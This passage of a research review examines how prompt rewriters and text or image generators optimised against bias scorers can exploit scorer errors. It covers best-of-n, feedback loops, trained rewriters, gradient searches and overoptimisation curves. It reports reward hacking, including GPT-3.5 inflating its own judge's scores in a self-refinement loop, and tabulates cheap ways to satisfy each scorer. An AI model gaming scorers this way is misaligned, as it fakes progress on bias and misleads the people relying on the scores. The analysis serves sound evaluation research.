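Recent studies report fairly good agreement between judge models and people. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark for disability bias, reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between its judges' scores and human ratings. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judge models matched the majority of four annotators on a stereotype measure for 77.5% and 80% of the stories. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though the annotators were two of the study's own authors.

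*DyMT-ESB* (2026) found moderate agreement between its judge and the human majority. When the annotators later saw the judge's label and reasons for the cases they had disagreed on, they accepted many of its labels. The researchers rightly don't count this as independent agreement, since the judge's reasons may have persuaded the annotators.

Smaller models do much worse without training for the task. When Shejole and Bhattacharyya gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters only their written definitions, the models' F1 scores for anti-stereotypes ranged from 0.01 to 0.44.

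Spelling can also affect judges' decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. The judge decides whether the answer supports one of two named people or neither. The researchers then put typing errors into about a quarter of the words.

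The weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its verdict from neither to one of the two people in 240 cases, about 11% of its neutral verdicts, and made the opposite change only twice. GPT-5.4 made 30 changes of the first kind and 24 of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Ryu and colleagues measured consistency, not correctness, and a judge that picks a person may not have picked the one the stereotype suggests. Still, the result implies that a rewriter could get a better rating from a weak judge just by correcting the user's spelling.

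The rubric can open or close loopholes, such as refusing to answer. *AccessEval* gives a refusal the lowest score, 1 out of 10. A rubric based only on whether the response contained a stereotype would presumably pass every refusal.

### How labels create false cues

A scorer can learn to react to a group's name if its training data contain too few harmless sentences with that name. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that two published stereotype detectors flagged "Not all Muslims are violent", and even "Humans eat food". An optimiser could avoid the flag on the first sentence by deleting the word "Muslims", although the original sentence rejects the stereotype.

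StereoDetect therefore includes 1,831 neutral sentences that name a group, and the classifier trained on it labelled both examples correctly. But these sentences may introduce a new cue, because they are facts from Wikipedia and false versions of those facts that GPT-4o wrote, while many of the stereotypes are short claims of the form "X are Y". A classifier could partly learn to distinguish encyclopedia prose from blunt claims, and a stereotype in formal language might then pass as neutral. This is an inference from how the researchers built the dataset. Scoring the same stereotype in both styles would test it.

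Classifiers may also use tone as a shortcut. GPT-4o wrote the anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people and was told to turn negative stereotypes into positive affirmations. On sentences about sexual orientation, the best classifier had an F1 score of 1.0 for both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that the contrast between negative and positive sentences may explain this. If so, the classifier may have needed only to recognise praise, and a rewriter could get a sentence classified as an anti-stereotype by adding words such as "resilient" and "confident".

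Treating anti-stereotypes as neutral causes a different error. One small model in their tests classified "Historians are athletic" as neutral, and another did the same with "Politicians are polite". An optimiser can then get full credit for replacing a stereotype with an equally sweeping claim in the opposite direction. This replacement is substitution, unless the people who set the target want anti-stereotypes.

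StereoDetect's definitions also fit image prompts poorly. "A photo of a male CEO" describes one person and makes no claim about CEOs in general, so it is not a stereotype under these definitions. A classifier trained on claims about groups might rate nearly every prompt for a portrait of one person as harmless, including the ones that produce the skew. To score image prompts, a developer needs labels for prompts, preferably based on the images they produce, as DJ-PO's were.

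Even closely related datasets can label remarks about individuals differently. Bhattacharyya co-wrote both the StereoDetect and StereoBias studies, but one of the examples of bias given to models in StereoDetect was a sentence about an Ethiopian man who goes to the river and is very tall, while StereoBias counts "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports." as neither biased nor stereotyped. A rewriter that put compliments about individuals into its prompts could therefore do well with a scorer trained on one dataset and badly with one trained on the other.

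The choice of annotators matters too. StereoBias used three annotators, all Indian, to label sentences that come mostly from a Western context. StereoDetect also used three, all master's students between 20 and 30. Strong agreement within such a small group doesn't show that people elsewhere would agree. StereoDetect also kept a neutral sentence only if all three annotators accepted it, so its training and test data lack the borderline cases that a search may well produce.

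Annotators' own views of a group may influence their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 US adults to rate eight social groups for traits such as friendliness and intelligence, and to label 56 social media posts as hateful or not. For each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, people labelled about 3% more posts about that group as hateful, and they disagreed less with one another about those posts.

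The researchers then studied 27,665 posts that trained annotators had labelled. This time they estimated the stereotypes from word embeddings, by measuring how close a group's name was to words for warmth and competence. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups further from these words. They then trained a BERT classifier 100 times on random parts of the data. The classifier was more likely to flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones when they mentioned these kinds of groups. It wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

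This evidence is old, the classifier's F1 score was only 0.48, some group names appeared in very few posts, and the last two steps did not measure the annotators' own beliefs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the errors follow common stereotypes than that annotators caused them. Whatever the cause, an optimiser could often improve its score from this classifier by changing "bisexual" to "Buddhist".

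### The cheapest way to satisfy each scorer

For each scorer, the table lists a simple change that could improve its rating without reducing social bias. "Cheapest" is a judgment about how little a rewriter or generator would have to change.

| Scorer | Cheapest way to satisfy it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model that receives a prompt | Add any description of the person, as in "male CEO" | Error found in DJ-PO's scorer |
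| Reward model for text | Apologise and decline, or change the length or layout | Cues that Ravuru and Srivastava found in preference data, not tested on a reward model |
| Stereotype classifier | Replace the claim with its opposite, or describe one person instead of the group | Errors and definitions in Shejole and Bhattacharyya |
| Toxicity or regard classifier | Delete the group's name, or name a group that the classifier flags less often | Errors of toxicity and hate-speech classifiers in Ravuru and Srivastava and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues; an inference for regard |
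| Language model that judges a text | Correct the spelling and punctuation | Unstable verdicts of weaker judges in Ryu and colleagues |
| Language model that judges a prompt | Add "ensure diversity" and "avoid stereotypes" | Inference, since the judge receives no images |
| Any scorer that receives one image at a time | Draw the same unexpected person every time | Follows from averaging single-image scores |
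| Count over a set of images | Balance the categories that the score counts and repeat everything else | Inference from the limited set of labels |

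## How the search for a better score finds the scorer's errors

The chance that an optimiser finds and exploits a scorer's error depends on how many candidates it tries and whether it uses earlier scores to choose the next ones. Researchers have studied such searches almost entirely with general scorers of image or text quality, so their results apply to stereotype scorers only by analogy.

### Keeping the best of several rewrites

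The simplest optimiser is *best-of-n*, which scores n rewrites of a prompt and keeps the one with the best score, as in the first CEO example. It needs only the scores, so it works even when the scorer is available only as an online service. DJ-PO is close to best-of-3, except that it stops as soon as a version passes the threshold.

A little statistics shows how much of the gain is real. Write the score as

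S = T + E,

where T is progress towards the target, E is the scorer's error and higher is better. Measure S and T in their own standard deviations, with the average candidate at 0. If S and T are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and the relation between them is linear) with correlation ρ, candidates with score s have an average T of ρ × s.

The best of 3 scores from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. If, for illustration, ρ is 0.49, the correlation between DJ-PO's scorer and its annotators' ranks, then the best of 3 gains an average of 0.41 standard deviations in T and the best of 100 gains 1.23. Less than half of the apparent gain is real, but a longer search still raises T.

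Even this may be too optimistic for DJ-PO, because its correlation comes from a mixture of plain and diverse prompts, which are easy to tell apart. Rewrites of a single prompt that all mention diversity differ much less, so the scorer may rank them less accurately. With a correlation of 0.1, the best of 100 rewrites would gain only 0.25 in T.

### Why a small trial can miss a fault

Now suppose that 1% of candidates contain a phrase that raises the score enough to win but has no effect on T. The chance that at least one of n candidates contains it is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 3% for 3 candidates and 63% for 100. When the phrase appears, the winner is only an average candidate on T. The last column of the table includes this effect.

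| Candidates | Gain in S without the phrase | Gain in T without the phrase | Chance that the phrase appears | Average gain in T with the phrase in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 3% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.68 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.96 | 22% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.23 | 63% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.59 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

When candidates can contain the phrase, the real gain peaks at around 25 candidates and then falls, while the score keeps improving. This overoptimisation comes from a fault that affects one candidate in a hundred.

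A developer who tries the system on 20 prompts, with three rewrites each, looks at 60 candidates. There is a 55% chance that none contains the phrase. If one does, it probably affects a single result, which has an excellent score and looks like a success. With 100 rewrites per prompt, the phrase would decide the outcome for about 13 of the same 20 prompts.

Checking the scorer's overall accuracy doesn't help much either. If the phrase lifts a candidate's score to 4 standard deviations above the mean, the correlation across all candidates falls only from 0.49 to 0.45. Some faults, such as DJ-PO's "male CEO" error, are worse because they lower T, while this one leaves it unchanged.

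### Language models that revise from scores

In best-of-n, no candidate depends on the scores of the others. OPT2I, which Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, feeds the scores back to the rewriter. Its aim is to make images match the user's prompt more closely:

1. The generator draws four images from the user's prompt, and a scorer rates how well they match it.
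2. A language model receives the prompt and its score and writes five new versions.
3. The generator draws four images from each version, and the scorer compares them with the original prompt.
4. The five best prompts so far, with their scores, go into the language model's next instruction.

The loop runs for up to 30 rounds, so it can try 150 rewrites and generate 600 images for one user prompt. Like best-of-n, it needs only the scorer's outputs, but it can exploit a fault faster. Once a phrase happens to score highly, it stays in the list of examples, and the language model is likely to copy it. A phrase that began in 1% of candidates could soon be in most of them.

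So far, the measured advantage of the feedback is modest. On a set of difficult prompts, OPT2I raised one consistency score by 24.9 points with one of the generators. Writing 150 paraphrases without feedback and keeping the best raised it by 22.2 points, so most of the gain came from trying many wordings.

Mañas and colleagues also found a clear error in this scorer, which turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions that a vision model answers from the image. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt scored 100%, although the images still had the wrong number of teacups. The researchers warn that optimising such scores might worsen their failures by finding prompts whose images meet the scorer's requirements "in an adversarial way".

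With only four images per prompt, a rewrite can also win by luck. Suppose a set-level scorer counts the women among four pictures of CEOs, and the generator has a 10% chance of drawing a woman whichever rewrite it is given. If each picture starts from fresh random noise, about 5% of the rewrites will produce two or more women by chance. Among 150 rewrites, the winner will almost certainly be one of these and appear to have reached parity. The scorer has counted correctly, but the next hundred pictures from the winning prompt will show about 90 men.

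*Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes RATTPO, a method that tries eight prompts in each of 20 rounds and generates three images per prompt. One language model writes the new prompts, using the eight best earlier ones as examples. A second receives 20 random earlier prompts with their scores and writes a one-line hint about how to score higher. Neither model receives a description of what the scorer measures.

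The hints are specific to the scorer. For a scorer of attractiveness and match to the prompt, one hint was to include full-body shots and detailed hands for a picture of a guitarist. For a scorer that checks the positions of objects, another was to state clearly what was on the left and right. With the first scorer, the average score rose from −0.33 to 0.57 without hints and to 0.68 with them. Hints from a search on a different scorer raised it only to 0.58. The results with hints varied by about 0.09 between runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

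RATTPO has not been run on a stereotype scorer, but a scorer with DJ-PO's fault might lead the second model to write the hint "mention the person's gender", which every later round would then try. But the hint would be in plain English, so an auditor could read it and notice the fault.

### One model as writer and judge

A language model can also act as both the rewriter and the scorer. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 judged an essay and suggested improvements, another copy revised it, and they repeated this for five rounds. Three human annotators scored each version against the same written criteria.

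The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking*, because it happens within a conversation, without any change to the models' weights. The judge's scores and the human scores both improved steadily only on grammar and punctuation.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the problem. Another copy of the judge, which received one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge received different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the human scores for GPT-4's later essays went up. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

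*KG-FairDiff* uses GPT-4o both to write prompts and to evaluate them. If GPT-4o wrongly predicts that a certain wording produces varied pictures, it will both write that wording and approve it, however often the loop repeats.

### Training the rewriter

Another option is to change the rewriter's weights so that it writes high-scoring prompts on the first attempt. Promptist, the system in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), starts with a language model trained on hand-engineered prompts. The model then tries out prompts, and reinforcement learning makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward combines the images' attractiveness with their faithfulness to the user's intention.

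Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, trained their rewriter on comparisons, because they found ratings of single images too noisy to trust. In each round, the rewriter writes several versions of a prompt, and a frozen generator draws an image from each. A judge model compares every pair of images on quality and match to the prompt. An image gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The rewrite with the most points, w, and the one with the fewest, l, then form a training pair with the loss

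−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here π is the probability the rewriter currently assigns to a rewrite, π₀ is the probability it assigned at the start of the round, β is a fixed constant, and σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula. Reducing the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Comparisons can reduce random noise in the judgments, but they don't remove a consistent error. If the judge always prefers the images from a certain wording for the wrong reason, that wording will keep winning its comparisons.

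Chen and colleagues also trained a second rewriter with attractiveness as an extra criterion. A different model, GPT-4o, compared the resulting images with those of DALL-E 3. For JanusPro, one of the image generators, the second rewriter raised the win rate for attractiveness from 18% to 61%. The win rate for match to the prompt fell from 39% to 32%, although the training reward also included that criterion. Adding a quality scorer to a debiasing loop could reduce the loop's progress on social bias in the same way.

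Training the rewriter requires many scores or comparisons and access to the rewriter's weights, but not to the scorer's. Its particular danger is that the rewriter can learn an exploit once and then apply it to every user's prompt, even after the operator removes the scorer.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of these methods is a reason to read the resulting scores with caution. They had Gemini-1.5-Flash give each image an overall mark and five sub-marks for qualities such as accuracy to the prompt and originality. For unrewritten prompts from one dataset, the overall mark was 73.1 and the average sub-mark was 73.5. PAG, a trained rewriter similar to Promptist, raised the overall mark to 83.6, but the average sub-mark fell to 70.0 and accuracy to the prompt fell from 69.0 to 52.5. With RATTPO, the overall mark rose by 15.9 points and the average sub-mark by only 5.5.

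The judge may weigh its sub-marks unequally, so the two numbers can differ for legitimate reasons. But selection probably explains part of the gap. RATTPO kept the best of 160 prompts, and the researchers reported the best of 16 for PAG. If the overall mark decided which was best, the winners were selected partly for overall marks that were high by chance.

### Following the scorer's gradient

An operator who has the scorer's weights can calculate its *gradient*, which gives the effect on the score of a small change to each number in the input. To replace a token (a word or part of a word) that has embedding e with one that has embedding e′, the approximate change in score is

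(e′ − e) · g,

where g is the gradient at that position. The optimiser can use this to rank every possible replacement at once, test the most promising ones with the scorer, keep the best and repeat. Some methods adjust the embedding itself and may end at a point that no real wording would produce. If the scorer rates images, the calculation also has to pass through the image generator, so the operator needs the generator's weights too.

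Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran 1,000 rounds of such a token search against Starling 7B-alpha, a general reward model for text. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text from a chat model, which is a modest gain for so much searching. The chat model would practically never have written that sequence, and a language model acting as rewriter would be unlikely to find such a string, but a token search does not favour natural language unless it is designed to. Similar searches can find triggers that steer regard, and image generators allow a related search over their starting noise.

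A search that uses gradients can be weaker than one that doesn't. Kim and colleagues tested DPO-Diff, which follows gradients but chooses only among synonyms and antonyms suggested by a language model. It scored 0.07 on the attractiveness and match scorer, while the best of 160 ordinary paraphrases scored 0.37.

| Optimiser | Access it needs | How hard it presses on the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Scores | Grows slowly with n; no candidate builds on another |
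| Language model with score feedback | Scores and a record of earlier attempts | Harder, because later candidates can copy a successful exploit |
| Trained rewriter | Many scores or comparisons, and the rewriter's weights | Hard during training; the rewriter can keep what it learned |
| Gradient search | The scorer's weights, and the generator's if the scorer rates images | Potentially hardest, because each step aims directly at a higher score; a narrow vocabulary weakens it |

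### The measured curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as scorers, optimised a language model's responses against them, and checked the results with the large model. These were general reward models, and the searches selected outputs or changed model weights but did not change prompts.

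To measure the amount of optimisation, they used *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the search has moved the distribution of responses from the original one. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the natural logarithm, which gives 0.4 for n = 3, 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality R followed these curves:

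- For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the scorer and differ between the two methods. The first curve is a parabola, so true quality rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that it does more than fit the original data.

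Larger scorers had a smaller β in best-of-n, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. DJ-PO's 200 rankings of six items amount to 3,000 pairwise comparisons, not far above that level. However, its scorer has only 769 parameters to learn and may need less data.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare different kinds of optimiser. Reinforcement learning reached the same score as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

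Training directly on preference pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits this kind of training. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

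### Errors with heavy tails

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. Random, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, as Gao and colleagues also point out. In the earlier calculation, the average T was ρ × s, a straight line that rises with the score if ρ is positive.

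Another possibility is that large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that T and E are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among candidates that score at least 6, the average T is about 3.2, because a score that high usually requires both parts to be large. If one candidate in 1,000 instead has an error of exactly 6, these faulty candidates make up about 98% of those that score at least 6, and their average T is 0.8.

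When the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, searching harder keeps finding larger ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the target T and its tail is heavy enough compared with T's, the average T of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches that of unselected candidates as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed enough, the average T can keep growing, provided that T has no upper limit.

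They also showed that a KL divergence penalty may fail to prevent this. A rewriter could produce ordinary prompts almost all the time and occasionally produce one with an enormous score. Its average score would then be high even though the rewriter had hardly changed.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. On 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model, Starling's rewards were roughly normal, although its rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret. This is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues say the independence assumption probably fails in practice. It clearly fails for DJ-PO's "male CEO" error, where the same word raises the score and reduces variety.

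Many bias classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how large a mistaken score can be. Reward hacking can still occur, because a skewed prompt with a mistaken score of 0.99 beats a good prompt with a correct score of 0.90.

### What more training data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality can rise by no more than

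σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a longer search can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it only very slowly. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM) would take about 8 trillion of them.

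They tested the rule using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they found the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest scorer and error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that each further gain takes many more comparisons.

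The pattern held slightly less closely when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The experiments did not use human preferences, and the theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which responses are good. The theory also counts only actual judgments, so paraphrases with copied ranks, like those in DJ-PO's training data, would not raise the ceiling.

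## When text generators are steered by regard and toxicity classifiers

Some researchers have steered text generators with classifiers of regard and toxicity. Neither kind of classifier measures stereotypes, but both concern the treatment of groups, so these results are more relevant to stereotype scorers than results for general reward models are. In several of the experiments, people also rated the generated text, so one can compare the gain in the score with the change that readers noticed.

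*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard because ordinary sentiment analysis misses much of how a text presents a person. For example, two popular sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. A regard label is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive, so a higher average means a group looks better. Regard can still miss stereotypes. Under the same researchers' later annotation guidelines, a person who works as a waitress has neutral regard, so a generator that made every woman a waitress and every man a mechanic might show no gap in regard between women and men.

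### A search for words that raise regard

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, searched for triggers that would make the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write less negatively about people. They changed only the input. The prompts were openings such as "The woman was described as", and they covered three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people.

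The search used 302 sample sentences that people had labelled for regard. For a trigger t, a group d and a regard label r, let

F(r, d; t) = Σ log P(y | t, x),

where the sum covers every prompt x about group d and every sample y with label r. P is the probability that the generator continues the trigger and prompt with that sample. For a pair of groups, the search then looks for the trigger that maximises

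Σ_d { α [F(neutral, d; t) + F(positive, d; t)] − β F(negative, d; t) }.

The weights α and β were both 1. A good trigger makes the neutral and positive samples more likely for both groups and the negative samples less likely.

This objective contains no term for the difference between the groups, so the gap closes only if the trigger happens to help the worse-treated group more. The researchers relied on experiments to show that it did. The logarithms are another weakness, because making a negative sentence a thousand times less likely improves the objective as much as making a positive one a thousand times more likely, even if the negative sentence was already so unlikely that the generator would never have written it.

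The search replaces tokens by the gradient method described earlier, but uses the gradient from GPT-2 instead of a scorer. It starts from six copies of the word "the", works from left to right and stops when no replacement helps. The researchers excluded tokens with digits or punctuation, because triggers with parentheses and similar marks led to poorer text. One search took an hour or two on a single graphics card.

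The researchers also tried the method on DialoGPT, a conversational model. Asked "What was Shanice known for?", the model answered "Fighting people?". With the trigger "MITkjRole Advent agile pace" before the question, it answered that she was a professor at MIT. For Molly, a typically White name, the answer changed from a great writer and comedian to a former administrator at a small consulting firm. The researchers picked the untriggered replies by hand, but the gap between the groups also narrowed on average. Average regard rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for typically Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for typically White ones. Among names that the search had not used, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

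The rise in regard is better supported than the narrowing of the gap. To test the original gap of 0.07, the researchers split the names at random 100 times and found that the gap between random halves had a standard deviation of 0.03. The original gap is about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, which is only moderately strong evidence. They reported 22.7, apparently because they divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits. With the same correction, the gap they found between male and female names is little more than one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance.

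### How independent was the grader?

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers generated 1,000 texts for each group under each of four conditions: no trigger, the mitigation trigger, a trigger meant to widen the existing gap, and a trigger meant to reverse it. The search found the last two by reversing parts of the objective. A regard classifier scored the texts. The mitigation triggers reduced the gap in negative regard for all three pairs, and the other triggers moved it in the intended directions.

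The classifier consists of three copies of the language model BERT, which vote on each label. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) report in *nlg-bias*, the public repository for their data and models, that it is 92% accurate on development data and 80% accurate on test data. The test set in the original study had only 30 sentences, so 80% appears to mean 24 correct answers. With so few sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

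The classifier had also trained on many of the sentences that the search used as targets. The search pooled the training, development and test files, which gave 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive samples. These totals match the full 2019 dataset of 302 sentences, 212 of which were training data for the classifier.

This overlap doesn't make the result an example of reward hacking. The search never used the classifier's scores or gradient, so it had no direct way to find strings that fool that particular model. (The researchers did compare triggers from different values of α and β by the text they produced. If they graded that text with the classifier, it influenced the choice among a handful of triggers.)

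The overlap weakens the classifier as independent evidence. A successful trigger makes GPT-2 write more sentences like the positive targets, and the classifier was trained to label those targets positive. If the annotators mislabelled some of them, the error affects both the search and the classifier. Both also depend on text that GPT-2 wrote from the same ten prompt openings. A classifier trained on different text, labelled by another group, would have been a better check.

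Human ratings provided a more independent check. Three annotators labelled the regard of 100 texts for each group and condition, and the researchers kept those with a clear majority label, which left between 59 and 100 per combination. The pattern in these labels resembled the classifier's. At these sample sizes, a share of about 30% is uncertain by 9 to 12 percentage points, so the human ratings confirm the large shifts but can't establish that a small remaining gap has closed.

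The classifier erred mostly by labelling texts more negatively than people did. It identified 87% of the texts that people called negative but only 65% of those they called positive, and people agreed with 69% of its negative labels. These figures combine all four conditions, so they give little indication of its accuracy on text from the mitigation triggers alone.

The annotators were also rating regard, so they could confirm that the text portrayed people more favourably but not that it had become less stereotyped. In examples generated with the mitigation triggers, one man has a "flirty attitude" and one woman is known for "her work on the kitchen". Neither description is plainly negative, but both fit familiar stereotypes.

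Some of the gain may come from the trigger changing the subject of the text. The trigger for Black and White people includes the camera brand "Leica" and the string "natureconservancy", and words about photography and nature became common in the text about both groups. One completion describes a Black person as known for "their love of nature". Annotators rated the text as slightly more grammatical than text without a trigger, so a fluency check would not reveal the change. A pleasant paragraph about wildlife would not meet the needs of a user who wanted a story about a lawyer.

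### Do the gains carry over to other measures?

Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, compared triggers with two other methods on six sets of prompts, mainly using GPT2-XL, which is about twelve times the size of the GPT-2 model in the earlier study. They had a classifier label the model's generated text as good or bad, then searched for a trigger that made the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. The search again did not follow the classifier's gradient, but the labels now came from a classifier rather than from people, so the classifier's mistakes went directly into the objective.

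The second method, which they call prompting, is closer to a rewriter loop. It places an instruction to avoid toxic or biased text before each prompt. The researchers had a language model revise a few handwritten instructions, then measured the toxicity or social bias of the text generated with each revision on a small set of prompts. They kept the best five and repeated this for ten rounds.

The third method, self-debiasing, leaves the user's prompt unchanged and alters how the generator chooses words. The generator also processes a version of the prompt that encourages toxic text, and the method lowers the probability of words that this version makes more likely.

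The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's texts with each fault, so lower is better. Human raters judged at least 540 texts per method for regard and at least 500 for the other two questions.

| Fault and who judged it | No mitigation | Prompting | Self-debiasing | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regard for the six groups, classifier | 25.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Negative regard for hundreds of groups, classifier | 18.5 | 18.4 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
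| Toxicity on one set of prompts (ToxiGen), classifier | 11.9 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| Negative regard for the six groups, people | 22 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, people | 20 | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| Contains a stereotype, ToxiGen prompts, people | 23 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

The trigger did improve regard for the six original groups, since people found negative regard in 15% of the texts instead of 22%. But when the researchers put hundreds of other descriptions of people into the same sentence openings, the same classifier found slightly more negative regard with the trigger than without it. Anyone who tests only the groups used in earlier work would miss this.

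The trigger also raised toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts from 11.9% to 17.2%, as measured by a different classifier. Human raters found no change, but with about 500 texts per method, the difference between two of their figures could be off by roughly five points, so they could have missed a small rise.

The classifier and the human raters also disagree about self-debiasing, but in the opposite direction. Self-debiasing nearly halved the toxicity rate measured by the classifier, but the rate measured by the raters only fell from 20% to 19%. A proportional fall would have brought the human rate to about 11%, which a sample of this size would have detected. This is not evidence of exploitation, because self-debiasing does not optimise against this classifier. The classifier and the raters may be measuring different things. The classifier's developers built it to detect implicit hate speech,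 while the raters looked for rude, disrespectful or offensive language.

The question about stereotypes is the closest of these to what a debiasing system is meant to reduce. None of the methods changed the answer by more than two percentage points, which is well within chance. Esiobu and colleagues regard the fall from 23% to 21% with the trigger as confirmation that it reduces social bias, but the difference is too small to confirm this. The ratings of regard and stereotypes came from different prompts, so they don't prove that the same texts gained in regard and kept their stereotypes. They do suggest that a developer should not expect a gain in regard to bring a similar reduction in stereotypes.

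*ROBBIE* also scores unequal treatment as the percentage of groups whose rate of toxic text may exceed the overall rate, so lower is better. With the trigger, the score on the ToxiGen prompts fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, or from 10 of 14 groups to 8, but the rate for the worst-treated group rose from 16.8–24.2% to 22.2–30.3%. If the threshold is each model version's own overall rate, as the definition implies, the score can improve because the generator has become more toxic about the other groups, and an optimiser using this score would not be penalised for that.

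Prompting worked better on BlenderBot 3, Meta's 175-billion-parameter conversational model. Negative regard for the six groups fell from 34.6% to 20.0% according to the classifier and from 23% to 13% according to human raters. Classifier scores for toxicity or negative regard also fell on all five other sets of prompts. Gay people remained the worst-treated of the six groups, but negative regard for them fell from about 47% to 28%. Human raters saw toxicity and stereotypes fall by three points each, though either change could be due to chance. They also found the text slightly less coherent.

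This is the most encouraging result in the study because human evaluators also found the main gain, even though the researchers had chosen the instruction by its score. They attribute the difference between the two models to the larger one's ability to follow instructions. As with DJ-PO, the instruction was not compared with one chosen without using scores, so the benefit of the selection itself is unknown. They did not try triggers on the larger model because the search can require too much computation.

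### When a toxicity score falls

Two studies from 2021 tested what happens when developers push a toxicity score very low. The studies changed the generator's training or how it selected words, not the prompts, but they are still useful for input optimisation because they show which text disappears when a classifier's score falls.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter text generator less toxic. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from its training data, discarded toxic-looking outputs, steered its internal calculations away from predicted toxicity, and combined these methods. They scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier whose higher scores mean that text is more likely to be toxic.

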